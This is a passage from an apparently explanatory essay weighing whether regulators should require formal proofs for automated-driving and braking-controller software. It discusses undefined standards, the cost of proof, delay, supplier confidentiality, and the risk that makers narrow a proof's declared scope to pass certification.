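A complete driving system fails all three conditions for a useful proof. The Alliance points out that "competent and careful human driver" has no defined baseline. The January draft also stated that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which the Alliance considers unachievable because of blocked sensors, the unpredictable behaviour of others and physical limits on stopping. Finite tests could not show that a system meets this rule in every situation, and a verifier could not begin without a definition of "cause". The definition of "other road user" is also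 disputed. GlobalAutoRegs' record of a May 2026 meeting describes a proposal to include animals, after which some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

Proof can still cover parts of such a system. Simon Burton, then responsible for vehicle systems safety at the supplier Bosch, wrote in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that formal verification can analyse an entire input space but scales poorly and needs very precise criteria. He suggested using it to check restricted properties of components such as the behavioural planner, which chooses manoeuvres. He said it could also reveal cases missing from the specification. He thought some tests with real vehicles would always be needed, because engineers cannot simulate triggers they don't know about.

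One promising part to prove is a monitor that overrides unsafe choices, like the one Prebet and colleagues added to their first highway network. A standard could require proof for the monitor and leave the large network to tests and a safety case. This works only for hazards the monitor can measure, since it cannot brake for a pedestrian no sensor has detected.

### The case against a mandate

Proof can take a great deal of work. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved in 2009 that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 11 more, or 20 including the tools and methods developed for it. At that rate, proving all the software in a car would be infeasible.

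Limiting the mandate to a small controller avoids most of this cost. Repeated road testing is also expensive, and Burton notes that it has to start again after any change to the function or its environment. An automatic verifier also has to rerun its analysis after a change, but for a small controller the extra cost is mostly computer time.

Delay is a more serious problem. NHTSA expects its braking rule to prevent at least 362 deaths a year. If demanding proof delayed the rule by a year, the proof requirement would have to prevent about that many deaths later to make up for it, and failures in a narrow band of speeds might not cause that many. This is a strong argument for issuing the basic braking rule first and adding a proof requirement later.

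Verifiers also need the program or the network's weights, which a carmaker may not have if it buys the software from a supplier. The Alliance already lists confidential business information among its concerns about the GTR. The supplier could run the verifier itself and have an independent laboratory check the result under a confidentiality agreement. This would fit the UN approval system fairly easily. Under American self-certification, the maker could keep the proof on file and hand it over if the agency investigated. Either way, someone outside the company needs access to the exact version in the car, because a proof about another version doesn't apply to it.

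Requiring formal certification could favour small neural networks that are easy to verify over larger ones that perform better. Suppose a large network misses 10 pedestrians in a million, two of them because of light fog. A smaller network is certified for light fog and misses none because of it, but misses 15 for other reasons. Requiring the certificate would raise the number of missed pedestrians from 10 to 15 per million.

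Kumar's earthquake models lost accuracy when constrained to obey the rules, which suggests that the worry is realistic. Training methods that make networks easier to verify may reduce the conflict, but a regulator can't assume they will remove it. Requiring proof only for the braking controller avoids the problem because the maker can keep the larger camera network.

A certificate can also create false confidence, especially if the maker chooses what it covers. The engine makers tuned their products to a known test. A maker required to supply a proof could shrink the declared input set until the product passed, for example by leaving out dusk or winter tyres. The Alliance notes that makers have a strong incentive to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition means more validation work. This also gives them a reason to define it narrowly. The standard itself should therefore fix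 the input set and the specification, as FMVSS No. 127 already fixes its ranges of speed and temperature. Inspectors could then focus their surprise tests on the proof's assumptions about sensors, brakes and weather.

A voluntary scheme like DO-333 avoids many of these objections, because makers use proof only where it saves them enough testing. But it would attract mainly makers who expect their proofs to succeed. The maker of the car with the faulty filter has eight passing tests and doesn't suspect a fault, so it has no reason to pay for a verifier. For a braking controller, where proof is affordable and a failure could kill, makers like this one are the most important to reach, and only a requirement would reach them.
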